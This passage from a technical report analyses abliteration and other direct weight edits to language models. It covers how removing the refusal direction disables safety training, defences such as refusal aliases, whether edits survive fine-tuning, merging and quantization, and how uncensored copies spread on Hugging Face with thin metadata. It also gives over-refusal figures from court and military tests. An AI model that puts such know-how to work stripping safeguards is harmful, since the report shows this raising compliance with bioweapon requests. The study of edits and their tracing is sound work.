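Correct reports rose far more than false ones, so a greater readiness to answer yes cannot account for most of the improvement. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion weights gave similar results. The researchers argue that chat models learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial depends partly on the same mechanism as refusal. In support of this, they fine-tuned ordinary chat models to affirm such states, and detection again rose substantially. The abliterated Gemma was more fragile and became incoherent when the injected vectors were stronger, so the team compared the two models using weaker ones.

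### Low-rank edits that protect refusals

Developers can use low-rank edits to defend refusals as well. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes that they edit a model before its first release, to make the refusal direction harder to find. In the simplest case, the change to a matrix that writes into the internal vectors is:

```
ΔW = (a − r)(rᵀW)
```

Here r is again a direction associated with refusal, and a is a random vector, the "alias". The row rᵀW has the same form as in abliteration, but the column is different, so the edit replaces the refusal signal with the alias instead of erasing it. Further low-rank changes to the matrices that take the internal vectors as input restore those matrices' original response, so the model still refuses.

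Truong then abliterated models with and without the defence and measured how much they still refused, with higher scores meaning more refusal. Llama-3-8B scored 7.85 with the defence and 5.69 without it, and the defence lowered its MMLU score by only 0.35 points. Gemma-2-9B scored −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it, but the defence harmed its capabilities much more, cutting its GSM8K accuracy from 56.2% to 33.6% even before abliteration. Truong tested only one form of abliteration, and the defence is useless if the unprotected weights are already public.

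A low-rank weight difference does not by itself show that someone removed a model's safety training, because protective edits can also be low-rank. Hurtado measured the share of ΔW's squared size that falls in its largest rank-one piece, where 1.0 means all of it. In one test, Hurtado used a published hardening method to restore refusals to an abliterated model. The model then refused every harmful request in the test, compared with 12% for an unhardened version, but the share was still 1.0. The share was also 1.0 after Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, and that model continued to refuse. An investigator who finds a low-rank difference therefore also needs to examine the model's behaviour or internal vectors.

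### Misuse and legitimate uses

The main objection to abliterated models is that they make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models on questions about biological weapons. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests, but compliance reached as much as 95% after abliteration or fine-tuning removed the safeguards.

The team also gave the models multiple-choice questions on related biology. Scores rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed them. Removing refusals therefore probably becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. These measures are indirect, because answering harmless biology questions correctly is different from giving someone usable help with a weapon.

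The same concern affects how companies release their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it slightly easier to remove refusals, but argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because fine-tuning could already remove them. This argument addresses only the risk added by one technique and does not show that models without refusals are harmless.

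People who want abliterated models point to legitimate work that ordinary models refuse to do. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries, including of rulings that describe sexual abuse in detail. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 such requests from public rulings. Llama 3.3 70B refused an average of 6.8% of them before abliteration and none after. The edit largely preserved the model's general ability but also made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests unrelated to the court's work.

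The court can also reduce refusals without abliteration. In a smaller test on the unedited Llama, a one-sentence instruction identifying the court halved the refusal rate. Unedited Qwen3 32B gave no refusals and added no warnings about sensitive content. Abliteration is therefore most useful to an institution that cannot easily switch models.

Switching models would help less with military questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, and the models answered between 1.5% and 66.7%. The team, from the military AI developer EdgeRunner AI, also abliterated one of the company's own models. Its answer rate rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. The edited model still refused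 29% of the questions, and the team concluded that a military model with no refusals would need more specialized training.

Security testers have a similar reason to want models that don't refuse, since authorized tests can involve requests that look like preparation for an attack. Safety researchers also need such models. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that developers underestimate the risk of releasing a model if they test it only with its safeguards in place, because others can remove them after release.

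These uses are a good argument for abliterated models within institutions that control access to them, but a weaker one for publishing the edited weights, because the publisher cannot limit a downloaded copy to court translations or authorized tests. Public copies have some research value, and both Fafuła and Hurtado relied on them. But a researcher who needs an abliterated model can often make one privately, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

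## What happens to an edit when a model is fine-tuned, merged or compressed

An edit changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights. After later fine-tuning, merging or compression, a derivative can retain most of the weight change but no longer behave as the editor intended. Researchers have tested these operations one at a time, but apparently not the whole route from E to Q, so some of what follows about M and Q is based on arithmetic and inference.

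### Fine-tuning after a knowledge edit

F's publisher trains E on new examples that probably never mention Malaysia. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits survive this kind of training, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, an older method in which a small, separately trained network converts a training gradient into an edit. They then trained the edited models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

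Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but by very different amounts. These are the success rates for 100 edits on the zsRE dataset, before and after training on the commonsense questions:

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.33% | 84.74% | 98.50% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 80.00% | 58.37% | 81.16% |
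| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 97.18% | 67.80% | 18.04% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.33% | 57.96% | 21.83% |

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that full fine-tuning damages more edits than LoRA is true only of Llama 2. Across all the zsRE tests with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning cut success by an average of 74% on Llama 2, 35% on GPT2-XL and less than 5% on GPT-J. LoRA did more damage on average on GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

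The training data mattered too. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, the edit success rate was 89.9% after DoRA training on the commonsense questions and 75.6% after DoRA training on HotpotQA. The team suspects that training data rich in facts does more harm to edits.

An average success rate can hide changes in individual edits. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 9 of those fail, and 4 that had failed now work. The success rate falls only from 90% to 85%. Cheng and colleagues' Edit Flip Ratio is the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

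On GPT-J, LoRA training gave a ratio of 5.0% for 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, 5.5% for 1,000 and 15.6% for 10,000. The highest ratio reported for this model is 25.3%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. Larger batches therefore seem more fragile, but even the smallest batch had 100 edits, while E has one.

The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure in the paper. For 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, the results on zsRE and CounterFact are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error because the two datasets define success differently. Some flip ratios also conflict with the success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the flip ratio after LoRA fine-tuning was 22.4%, but the success rate fell by less than 5 points from 99.1%. Edits that went from failing to succeeding can't explain the gap, because fewer than 1% had failed before fine-tuning.

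### Edited facts and originally learned facts

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, asked whether edited facts are more fragile than facts a model learned in its original training. They chose 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew with some confidence and edited them using ROME and other methods. They also tracked 100 known facts that they left unedited. Then they trained the edited models in four ways: on web text, on factual statements, on classifying film reviews and on following instructions. They removed training text that shared key words with the tested facts, to avoid contradicting or reinforcing those facts.

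Editing alone reduced the model's accuracy on unedited facts from 100% to about 80%. Fine-tuning then left that accuracy almost unchanged, but the edited facts were generally retained less well, even though the model had been far more confident about them, giving the new answers probabilities above 99%. A further test on Llama-3-8B, using only instruction data, had similar results.

One of the ROME edits changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. This fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text, and after two passes the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. "Microsoft" did not return to the top three.

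Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in some of their erased edits. One edit had changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". If F's training erased the edit about Malaysia, F might likewise name Jakarta instead of Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, and its wrong answer would no longer show what the editor had inserted.

Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because the model learned them from many differently worded texts and stores them across many layers. An edit usually relies on a single phrasing and changes only a few layers. Their results offer some support for this, since ROME edits survived best when the training data had the same format as the edited statements.

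### Why AlphaEdit's changes often fade faster

Cheng and colleagues think fine-tuning can easily overwrite AlphaEdit's changes because those changes lie in directions in which the stored keys have only small components. Changing the weights along those directions barely affects the model's performance on the new training data.

That explanation is incomplete. In its basic form, training changes a matrix only along the directions of the inputs that reach it. In the earlier two-by-two example, AlphaEdit's row was (1, −0.75) and the protected key was (0.6, 0.8). The row is perpendicular to the key, so training only on inputs along (0.6, 0.8) could not remove the edit. The damage may instead come from changes in earlier layers. If those changes slightly alter the key for the question about Malaysia, the edited matrix may no longer give the intended output.

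### Training only some layers

Cheng and colleagues also looked for an efficient way to remove unwanted edits. They made 100 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2 and then trained only the edited layers. The edits' success rate on CounterFact fell from 96% to 66%. The model scored 65% on the new task, compared with about 82% after training on all layers.

The paper reports that training all the layers removed fewer edits, leaving 98% of them working. But this figure and the 90.55% given for 1,000 edits match the GPT2-XL results elsewhere in the paper. In the Llama 2 results there, only 61% of 100 edits still worked after DoRA and 66% after LoRA. If those are the right figures for comparison, training only the edited layers has no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

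Findings also differ on whether leaving the edited layers unchanged protects an edit. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers, edit success still fell to 72%. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL lasted as well as original ones when they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48. When they trained five layers at a time, the edits degraded most if those layers were centred on the edited one. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang tested single edits in one layer, while Cheng and colleagues tested batches of edits spread over several layers.

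Both studies rely heavily on old models. GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) do not represent current models, and Llama 2 (2023) is only slightly more representative. The newest model with usable results is Llama 3.1 8B (2024). After 1,000 MEND edits and DoRA training, its success on zsRE fell from 82.2% to 63.4%. Cheng and colleagues excluded a DeepSeek model because too many edits failed even before fine-tuning. The evidence shows that ordinary fine-tuning can erase an edit or leave it working, but it does not provide a reliable survival rate for a single edit in a current model.

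### Fine-tuning after abliteration

The direct evidence on whether abliteration survives ordinary fine-tuning is thin, and most of it comes from one study. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, abliterated five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights and then fine-tuned them in full. On a test of 100 harmful requests, the average refusal rate was:

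- 90% for the original models
- 6% after abliteration
- 61% after abliteration and supervised fine-tuning on general instructions
- 7% after abliteration and reinforcement learning on a different dataset

Recovery under supervised fine-tuning varied widely. Llama-3-8B recovered to a refusal rate of 45%, Qwen3-14B to 86%, and SOLAR-10.7B to 62%, just above its original 60%.

The team estimates that only about 0.1% of the supervised training examples (roughly 260 of 262,144) contained refusals, but these were apparently enough to bring back much of the old behaviour. The same training hardly changed the unedited models, whose average refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs used different data and settings, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning generally disturbs an edit less.

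Even where refusals returned, the edit remained in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the fine-tuning change pointed directly against the edit's ΔW. In 20 runs, half of which used a different edit that shortened the models' answers, fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. The models must have regained refusals in some other way, which the team did not trace.

If E were an abliterated model, F could refuse harmful requests much as B does and still contain almost all of the edit, so testing F's refusals would not reveal the edit. Such a test could also suggest an edit where none was made. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in a model that nobody has abliterated, and that full fine-tuning weakened them more than LoRA did on the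 same model.

Glass and colleagues used only one dataset for each kind of training and did not vary its share of refusals. They expect the edit to remain in the weights under LoRA too, since LoRA is more limited in how it can change them, but they did not test this.

### How merging divides an edit

M is the average of F and G. For any one matrix, let D be the edit in E, T the change from F's later training and S the change from G's training. Then:

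```
F = B + D + T
G = B + S

M = (F + G) / 2
  = B + D/2 + T/2 + S/2
```

M contains half of the edit and half of each fine-tune's own changes. Merging M equally with another clean relative of B would leave a quarter of the edit, and another such merge would leave an eighth.

Averaging is only one way to merge models. In task arithmetic, the person making the merge adds each parent's difference from B at a chosen strength:

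```
M = B + p(F − B) + q(G − B)
```

If p and q are both 0.5, this is the same as the average, and if both are 1, M gets the whole edit. So if a page lists F and G as parents but omits the strengths, readers can't tell from it how much of an edit M could have inherited. An investigator can sometimes estimate the proportions from the weights.

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows an arc between the two parents instead of a straight line. The difference is tiny for closely related models. Bin Adil and Aamir note that fine-tunes of the same base usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. At 0.99, the midpoint of the arc takes 50.1% of each parent instead of 50%, so it too contains about half of the edit.

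TIES and DARE work on individual entries of the parents' weight differences. TIES discards the smallest entries in each difference. At each remaining position, it picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across the parents and combines only the values with that sign. DARE sets a random share of the entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops half the entries, it doubles the others.

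Averaging changes an edit's size but not its form, so half of a rank-one edit still has rank one. TIES and DARE can destroy that form. Keeping only the four largest entries of the three-by-three edit from the start of this report gives a matrix of rank two:

```
  0   0   0
  4   0   0
  6   3  −3
```

Each entry in F is the sum of the edit and the changes from later training, and TIES chooses which entries to keep based on that sum. A small edit spread over a whole matrix could lose many of its entries if the training changes are larger. DARE preserves the edit on average, but its random choices make the result noisier.

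### Half an edit and its effect on behaviour

The algebra is just as simple for abliteration. If the full edit removes r(rᵀW) from a matrix, the half-strength version is:

```
W' = W − ½ r(rᵀW)

rᵀW' = rᵀW − ½ (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = ½ rᵀW
```

The last step holds because r has length 1, so rᵀr = 1. Leaving aside the changes from F's and G's training, each matrix in M still produces half of its original output along the refusal direction. In the earlier two-by-two example, the original output was (5, 10), with a component of 11 along r. With the edit at half strength, the output is (1.7, 5.6), with a component of 5.5.

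This doesn't mean M refuses half as often. Abliteration changes many layers, and a weaker refusal signal from one layer can affect what later layers add to it. The model's choice of words can also change abruptly when one option becomes more likely than another.

A knowledge edit is a simpler example. Suppose B scores Kuala Lumpur 5 and Singapore 1, and answers with the higher-scoring city. If the full edit changes the scores to 2 and 8, halving the change gives 3.5 and 4.5, and the model still answers "Singapore". If the full edit changes them only to 3 and 5, halving the change gives 4 and 3, and the model answers "Kuala Lumpur" again. Scores in real models don't change this proportionally, and direct tests of knowledge edits after merging appear to be scarce or absent.

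Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, did test abliteration at partial strength. They merged abliterated versions of three models back into the originals at five strengths and gave the results 400 harmful requests. A response counted as harmful compliance only if two automated judges agreed. With task arithmetic, the compliance rates were:

| Strength of the abliterated model's difference | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
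|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 26.8% | 18.2% | 50.7% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 24.7% | 57.8% |
| 0.6 | 46.0% | 30.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 62.7% |
| 1.0 | 60.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% |

Strength affects behaviour differently even in models of similar size. At a strength of 0.6, Qwen showed 65% of the full increase in compliance, while Llama showed 38%. Qwen had nearly all of the increase by 0.8, but Llama's largest jump came after that.

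The effect of merging also depends on the edit. Another publisher's abliterated version of the same Qwen model complied with 68% of the requests. Merging it at a strength of 0.6 raised compliance to 62%, achieving nearly 90% of the edit's full effect.

Linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES gave almost the same results as task arithmetic. But these tests were simpler than the merge that produces M, because the donor's difference in the main comparison consisted almost entirely of abliteration, while F also contains the effects of later fine-tuning.

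### Unsafe behaviour in merged models

Researchers were concerned that merges could pass on unsafe behaviour before these tests were run. According to Ma and colleagues, Hammoud and others showed in 2024 that merging specialist models into a safety-trained one without precautions could weaken its safeguards. Hammoud's group proposed adding synthetic safety data and using it to choose the merge proportions.

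The newer results show that one edited parent can make a merge less safe, but that an unsafe merge doesn't prove a parent was edited. When Ma and colleagues merged a harmless mathematics fine-tune into Mistral-7B, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 48% to as much as 67%, about as high as with the abliterated model. The same kind of merge did not raise compliance in Qwen or Llama. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that merges can show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents had.

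Merging can dilute safety training just as it dilutes an edit. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. So if M refuses less than B, the cause could be ordinary merging or fine-tuning as well as an inherited edit.

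### What rounding does to an edit

Rounding during quantization doesn't simply erase an edit, even if the edit changed each entry of a matrix by much less than the gap between allowed values.

Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the edit adds 0.01 to every entry. An entry of 0.23 becomes 0.24, and both round to 0.2, so the edit has no effect there. An entry of 0.245 becomes 0.255, which rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, about one entry in ten crosses a rounding boundary and changes by 0.1, so the average change is still about 0.01.

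The edit's changes also add up, whereas rounding errors mostly cancel. Each output of the large Llama-3.1-8B matrices described earlier is a sum over 14,336 inputs. Suppose these inputs all have the same size, the edit's row matches the key, and a typical rounding error is ten times the edit's change to an entry. For the edited key, the edit's changes all push the output the same way, so their sum is 14,336 times one change. The rounding errors have mixed signs, and if they are independent, their sum is typically only about 120 (roughly the square root of 14,336) times one error. The edit's total effect is then about 12 times that of the rounding. In M, which has half the edit, the effect would still be about six times that of the rounding.

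Measurements broadly show that knowledge edits can survive moderate rounding. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined edits to Llama-3-8B with quantization to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, averaging results over ten batches of 50 edits. At 4 bits, MEMIT scored about 0.93 out of 1 on the edited answers with AWQ quantization and 0.84 with GPTQ. Reversing the order of editing and quantization changed these scores by at most 0.03. Scores fell most steeply between 4 and 2 bits.

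Edits made by training a LoRA adapter were much more fragile under GPTQ. They scored only about 0.58 at 4 bits, and the order of editing and quantization made a large difference. MMLU scores stayed close to 0.59 for all these combinations, so testing general knowledge did not reveal the problems.

Quantization may be more likely to undo an edit that merging has already weakened. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that quantization reduces models' recall of facts in general, with larger losses in smaller models of the same family. Recall fell most for the kinds of facts that the original model answered less reliably. By the same logic, if M only narrowly preferred "Singapore", rounding might switch Q's answer back to "Kuala Lumpur".

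No comparable measurement seems to exist for abliteration, but a rough calculation suggests that it should survive 4-bit rounding. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 for a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, which corresponds to a rounding error about 6% the size of the weights. In the earlier idealized example, removing one of 4,096 equally strong directions changed the weights by only 1.6%, so the total rounding error is larger than the edit. But if the error is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the part along r is only about 0.1% of the weights' size, a sixteenth of what abliteration removed. Its pattern would also be unrelated to the original refusal signal.

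Tests of unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen information, give mixed support for this estimate. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), most of the effect survived when researchers quantized the altered model, with somewhat larger losses at 4 bits. However, that method uses learned gates rather than low-rank edits. Glass and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which quantization restored information a model was supposed to have forgotten, and they warn that quantization might affect abliteration similarly.

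## How edited models spread on hubs and what the metadata records

Good counts exist only for edited models whose publishers have removed the refusals. People repackage these models more than twice as often as they make new ones, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). For that paper, the AI security company 10a Labs examined Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is the online folder that holds a model's files and description.

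### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected every repository from 15 publishers already known for such models. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were:

- 3,471 original "uncensored" models, whose publishers had deliberately weakened the refusals
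- 8,164 compressed redistributions, which are repackaged and typically quantized copies of existing uncensored models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious

The counts divide abliterated models into originals, merges and compressed redistributions. They have no separate category for ordinary fine-tunes of edited models, so they are of little help in tracking how edits spread through further training.

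10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals). Some publishers' models are copied far more often. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the publisher huihui-ai's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9.

Three accounts published 52% of the redistributions: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). The mradermacher account takes public requests for models to convert and has received about 3,000 discussion posts or threads. RichardErkhov had published more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so uncensored models were a small share of its output. The original publishers don't need to be involved in redistribution. 10a Labs saw no sign that these publishers coordinated with the people who copied their models, and only 24% of the publishers also released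 compressed copies.

The supply of originals has grown too, largely because of Heretic, a tool that abliterates a model with a single command. Publishers released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic came into use in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026.

Direct weight edits probably make up a large part of recent output, but the total of 3,471 doesn't show how many there are, because 10a Labs also counted models whose publishers had removed the refusals by fine-tuning, for instance by training on examples with all refusals filtered out. For 21% of the originals, the metadata didn't indicate the technique. Some publishers combine techniques. For example, the AI service Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model made with both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, another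 name for the weight edit used in abliteration. Other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

The search relied heavily on keywords, so it would tend to miss an uncensored model with an ordinary name and description. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and 10a Labs did not check a sample by hand or measure how often the classification was wrong. The totals count repositories, so identical weights can be counted more than once. The study did not cover other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

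An earlier paper, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), counted 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour. The two counts used such different methods that the difference between their totals does not measure growth.

### Why copies outlast the original

A quantized copy contains a complete set of weights, so it runs without the model it came from. If Hugging Face or the publisher deleted E, F, M and Q would all keep working. New users couldn't run a separately published LoRA adapter for E, however, because they would need E's weights.

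The copies are also in other people's accounts, and some are on other sites. 10a Labs points in particular to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which has its own model library. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Someone who installs such an application may never see the model's Hugging Face page, let alone the original model's page.

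10a Labs did not measure how many copies survive when their originals are deleted, so this argument depends on how hubs work. The closest thing to a test is Triangle104, an account whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 redistributions persist as copies elsewhere, but does not say how many. The disappearance also took down 11% of the copies in the study, which shows that removing a single large redistributor can remove many copies at once.

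Deleting a model can make an edit harder to trace. If F's page names E as its parent but E has been deleted, readers can no longer download E's weights to compare them with B's.

### What a model's page contains

Most of what a Hugging Face page shows about a model's origins comes from the model card, a text file with a block of structured metadata at the top. Hugging Face recommends model cards but doesn't require them, according to *Building a model card*, a lesson in its online course. The company's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* likewise leaves it to the uploader to include information about training.

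The most important field for lineage is `base_model`, where the publisher names one parent or, for a merge, several. As of June 2026, Hugging Face lists four possible relations between a model and its parent: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized. These links form a family tree, which readers can follow up to a model's declared ancestors. They can also filter the hub for models that declare a given parent. Someone who discovered the edit in E could use this filter to find its derivatives and warn their users, but it would find F only if F's publisher had named E.

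| Part of the page | Who supplies it | What it could reveal about the edit in E |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the model card | The publisher, sometimes with software that writes it automatically | A description of the edit, if the publisher includes one |
| Tags | The Hub computes most of them from the card's metadata, and the publisher can add any others | A word such as "abliterated", if the publisher adds it |
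| `base_model` | The publisher or the uploading software | The name of the parent, B |
| Relation to the parent | The Hub infers it unless the publisher sets it | Nothing, because no value means "direct edit" |
| Commit history | The Hub's version control | Changes to the files after the first upload |

The documentation describes no check on whether the named parent or the relation is correct. The web form does check the task field, accepting only valid labels such as text generation, but a valid label doesn't establish that the model can do the task.

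An honest publisher of E would have no accurate relation to enter, because E is not a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The Hub would probably infer "fine-tune", and the publisher could record the edit only in a tag or in the text of the card. Other hubs may have the same limitation. OpenCSG's *Model Tree*, which documents a similar feature on another hub, lists fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations, but no direct edits.

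Commit history works like the version history of a document, but it can't reliably fill this gap because it records only what is uploaded to the Hub. If the publisher of E had first uploaded B's weights and then replaced them with edited ones, the history would show when the files changed, though not what the change did. When a publisher edits a model on their own computer and uploads only the result, the Hub has no earlier version to show.

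### How often the records are missing or wrong

Studies of these records give very different figures, mostly because they examine different sets of models and count different things.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, investigated whether model cards name the correct parent. Of the more than 800,000 Hugging Face models they looked at, at least 36% had no card. They used Llama 3 to read the existing cards and found that about 35% contained no useful information about which model the publisher had started from. That left roughly 330,000 models with informative cards, about 40% of the total.

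Many of those cards named only the original model at the root of the family. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000, or about a fifth of all the models, identified the actual parent. The estimate is two years old and rough, but it concerns the mistake that matters most for finding an edit. If F's page names B instead of E, the page looks well documented but leaves out the edited model.

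Other figures show only how many models name a parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face do. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, an online tool for browsing family trees, puts the figure at 37.95%. Its count is undated but covers about 887,000 models, so it must date from when the hub was much smaller. The two counts may define a named parent differently, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that documentation got worse.

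The figures for missing cards also conflict. The 2025 atlas paper puts the share of models without a card at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which examined 1.86 million models later that year, found cards for 67.04%, so about a third had none, close to the 36% from 2024. The atlas paper's 60% may be the earlier study's figure for missing and uninformative cards combined.

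A card can also lose information from one generation to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Nearly all models in family trees had a card, but this is partly because the `base_model` field is in the card's metadata, so models without a card are usually missing from the trees.

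Even a completed field may be unreliable. The same study compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that about 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. Many changes were from restrictive to permissive terms, sometimes apparently against the parent's conditions. These changes may not have been meant to deceive, but they show that the Hub can display a claim that the parent's page contradicts.

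The hub's metadata is often incomplete even for popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 different models. Trained, paid annotators worked out missing details, such as which models these derived from.

### Filling the gaps from other files

Model repositories usually contain another clue, a configuration file that the loading software needs to rebuild the model's structure. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used these files, together with model cards and tags, to study 317,133 language models. They found text naming a starting model for 93.46% of the models, far above the other estimates.

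Much of that text was useless to outsiders. Software often fills in the parent's name automatically. If the publisher loaded the parent from a folder on their own computer, the name can be a temporary path such as `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`. The team kept only the parents it could find in its own dataset, which left 150,951 parent-child pairs. Because a merge counts as several pairs, at most 48% of the models had a parent the team could confirm existed. The team did not check the weights to see whether the named parent was the real one.

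The team also tried to determine how each model's publisher had made it. It searched for keywords in the configuration file, then the tags, and finally the model's name, and identified a method for 47.31% of the models. The seven possible methods included fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation, but not direct editing. The team treated "instruct" and "chat" as signs of fine-tuning, so an abliterated model that kept "Instruct" in its name could easily be classified as fine-tuned.

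Ajibode and colleagues then trained a program to predict the missing labels from the model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This raised the number of traceable chains of methods from 31,795 to 131,788. The extra chains are useful, but they are predictions rather than records of what anyone did. The method works partly because some operations change the settings. Quantization, for example, often adds one for the number of bits. A direct edit can leave every setting unchanged, and because the program always chooses one of its known labels, it would have to give an edited model the wrong one.

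This study's January 2025 snapshot may also be incomplete. It contains 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header row, so a spreadsheet's row limit may have cut it off.

### Completeness depends on the sample

Estimates of how many models declare a licence range from 8% to 73% and depend heavily on which models are counted, even though licences have their own metadata field and are easier to count than true parents. The 32% in the table below comes from an earlier study of 159,000 models, which *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes. The 73% figure comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which covers only models with more than 100 downloads.

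| Source | Models covered | Share with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2025 | Hugging Face as a whole | 8% |
| Earlier study summarized in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 models | 32% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models with a configuration file | 40.77% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 73.14% |

The researchers also searched different parts of the repositories. Ajibode's team searched four, including the free text of the model card, which would raise its figure. Models that people download are probably better documented than abandoned experiments, but the table can't show how much of the range this explains.

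For each model, Erfan and colleagues used a program to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's components, licences, datasets and other details. The program scores each list for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. Basic identifying fields were always present, but the part drawn from model cards averaged only 19.51%.

Counting filled fields can overstate how well models are documented. Nearly every listing had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained meaningful information. The program can also understate what publishers documented. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe across so many cards, and the researchers acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results.

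The scores carry little information about lineage, because the team's list of measured fields has no entry for the parent model. Many of the 269 models with the top score were repackaged or quantized versions of well-known models, so a copy like Q could get the top score even if nobody knew about the edit in E.

### The example chain on the hub

Suppose every publisher in the example chain fills in `base_model` correctly. The family tree would then contain these links:

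```
B --fine-tune--> E --fine-tune--> F --merge--> M --quantized--> Q
B --fine-tune--> G ---------------merge------> M
```

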